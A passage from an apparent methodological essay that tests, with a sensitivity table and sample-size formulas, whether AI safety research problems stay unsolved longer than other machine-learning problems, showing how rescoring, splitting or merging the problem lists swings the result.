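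Even an adjustment that answers the right question can go wrong if an unmeasured factor affects both the mediator and the outcome. Spam and fraud have opponents because attackers can make money from them, and the same money leads email providers and banks to pay for defences. Jailbreaks can have opponents who are just curious. If a researcher compares only problems that have opponents, the unclaimed ones will tend to have more money at stake, so they may have better defences for reasons unrelated to safety. *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* warns that controlling for a mediator in such cases can create an apparent direct effect where none exists.

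### Rescoring, splitting and merging

Changing a few judgements in the table of records can make the gap look convincing or remove it. The table below counts a problem as persisting only if it is still open. Unless noted, each row makes its change to the original scores, without the changes in other rows. The last column gives the one-sided p-value from Fisher's test.

| Change | Safety-labelled problems still open | Unclaimed problems still open | p |
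|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 of 10 | 4 of 12 | 0.10 |
| Score reward hacking as worked around and changed conditions as much reduced | 5 of 10 | 4 of 12 | 0.36 |
| Make those two changes and score prompt injection as solved | 4 of 10 | 4 of 12 | 0.55 |
| Score pretraining on little text as worked around and leave out composition in general | 7 of 10 | 2 of 11 | 0.02 |
| Move losing old skills to the safety list | 7 of 11 | 4 of 11 | 0.20 |
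| Leave out the three problems with only one set of scores | 5 of 8 | 3 of 11 | 0.14 |
| Split jailbreaks into seven problems | 13 of 16 | 4 of 12 | 0.01 |
| Merge both lists into broad headings | 5 of 6 | 4 of 4 | 1.00 |

Two defensible changes to the safety scores raise the p-value to 0.36, and two defensible changes to the unclaimed list lower it to 0.02. Someone who chose the scores after seeing the results could therefore support either conclusion without making an obvious mistake.

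Splitting and merging problems have even larger effects. Counting Anwar and colleagues' seven subheadings on jailbreaks and related attacks as separate open problems makes the gap statistically significant without any new evidence. In the last row, the 12 unclaimed problems are merged into four: forgetting, sample efficiency, compositional generalization and long inputs. Each of these counts as open if any of its parts is. The safety problems are merged into six: side effects, exploration, false statements, oversight, reward hacking with sycophancy, and robustness to changed conditions and attacks. Under these broad headings, the unclaimed problems remain open more often than the safety problems.

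The stricter rule, which counts a problem as ended only if it is rated "solved", gives a p-value of 0.29 with the original scores. This rule hardly distinguishes the groups because so few problems on either list are solved.

### How many problems a useful test needs

Suppose the true persistence rates are p₁ for safety problems and p₂ for others. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference with a one-sided test at the 5 percent level, a researcher needs approximately this many problems in each group:

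n = 6.2 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

With the invented rates of 60 and 33 percent, n is about 40 problems in each group. Fisher's test is more conservative with small samples and requires about 50. If the true rates were 50 and 40 percent, n would be about 300.

These figures assume that the problems are independent. If they come in clusters of m problems whose outcomes have a correlation of r, the required number grows by a factor of

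1 + (m − 1)r

With clusters of three and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 2, so each group needs 100 problems instead of 50. Such clusters are likely. Marcus, for example, traced four problems to one cause.

Grouping problems by whether they have an opponent or a moving target again raises the number of problems needed, because a group adds to the comparison only if it contains problems from both lists. The invented example has only two unclaimed problems with either feature. The researcher would need to look for more in fields such as fraud detection, using dated lists so that she doesn't pick only problems that stayed unsolved.

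Existing lists are much too short. The 2016 agenda, Lake and colleagues' paper and Marcus's list have only 20 entries between them, some of which overlap. Xue and colleagues built a larger source, a database of the research problems and stated limitations that a language model extracted from each paper. A researcher could draw a random sample of the limitations reported in 2020, check them against the papers, and sort them by whether a safety agenda had named them at the time. Both groups would then come from the same source at a similar level of detail, and the sample would include problems that researchers later solved and forgot. However, it would allow only about six years of follow-up so far, and many of the limitations would still need a frozen test before anyone could score them.
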